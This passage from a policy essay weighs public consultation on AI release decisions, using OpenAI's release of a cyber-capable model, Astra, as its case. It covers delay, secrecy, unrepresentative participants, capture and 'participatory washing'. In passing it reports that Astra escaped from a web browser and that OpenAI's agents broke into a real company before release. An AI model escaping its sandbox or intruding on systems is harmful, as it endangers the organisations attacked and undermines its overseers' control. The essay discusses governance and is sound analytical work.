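The most obvious drawback is delay. The code took about ten months, while OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning about Astra to the release. No open consultation fits into 27 days, and a long one would have delayed defenders' access to useful tools. But OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of decision. It published a framework with levels of dangerous cyber capability in December 2023, so it had more than two years to ask small hospitals how they would cope with a model at the highest level.

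Secrecy is harder to deal with. Jauhar and colleagues point out that attackers could join a consultation to learn a system's weaknesses, and they recommend vetting participants and limiting what each one sees. They describe a "decision sieve", in which each group receives the information relevant to its part of the decision, in a form it can understand. A hospital manager can say how many weeks it takes her to install a fix, which OpenAI had reason to want to know, without learning how Astra escaped from a web browser. But whoever decides what each group sees can also withhold embarrassing facts.

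The people who take part in consultations may not resemble those they speak for. In India, according to Jauhar and colleagues, consultations on AI have mostly involved industry representatives, officials, and a few legal researchers and technology academics. A national hospital association might send someone from a large teaching hospital with its own security team. Choosing small hospitals at random from a list, and paying those who take part, would cost little and partly avoid this problem.

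Powerful groups can also take over a consultation. For example, Jauhar and colleagues cite critics who accuse technology magnates of talking up the danger that AI will end humanity to distract lawmakers from present harms. The accusation is somewhat convincing when the danger is remote, but less so for cyber attacks, since OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company before Astra went on sale.

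A consultation may change nothing and still make the decision look fair, which Jauhar and colleagues call participatory washing. There are two simple checks for this. Before the consultation, the organiser should name an option that responses could still change. Afterwards, it should publish what it did with each main proposal, as the AI Pluralism Index requires. If OpenAI had invited comments on 2 September, the day after it declared its safeguards sufficient, it could have passed the second check but would almost certainly have failed the first.
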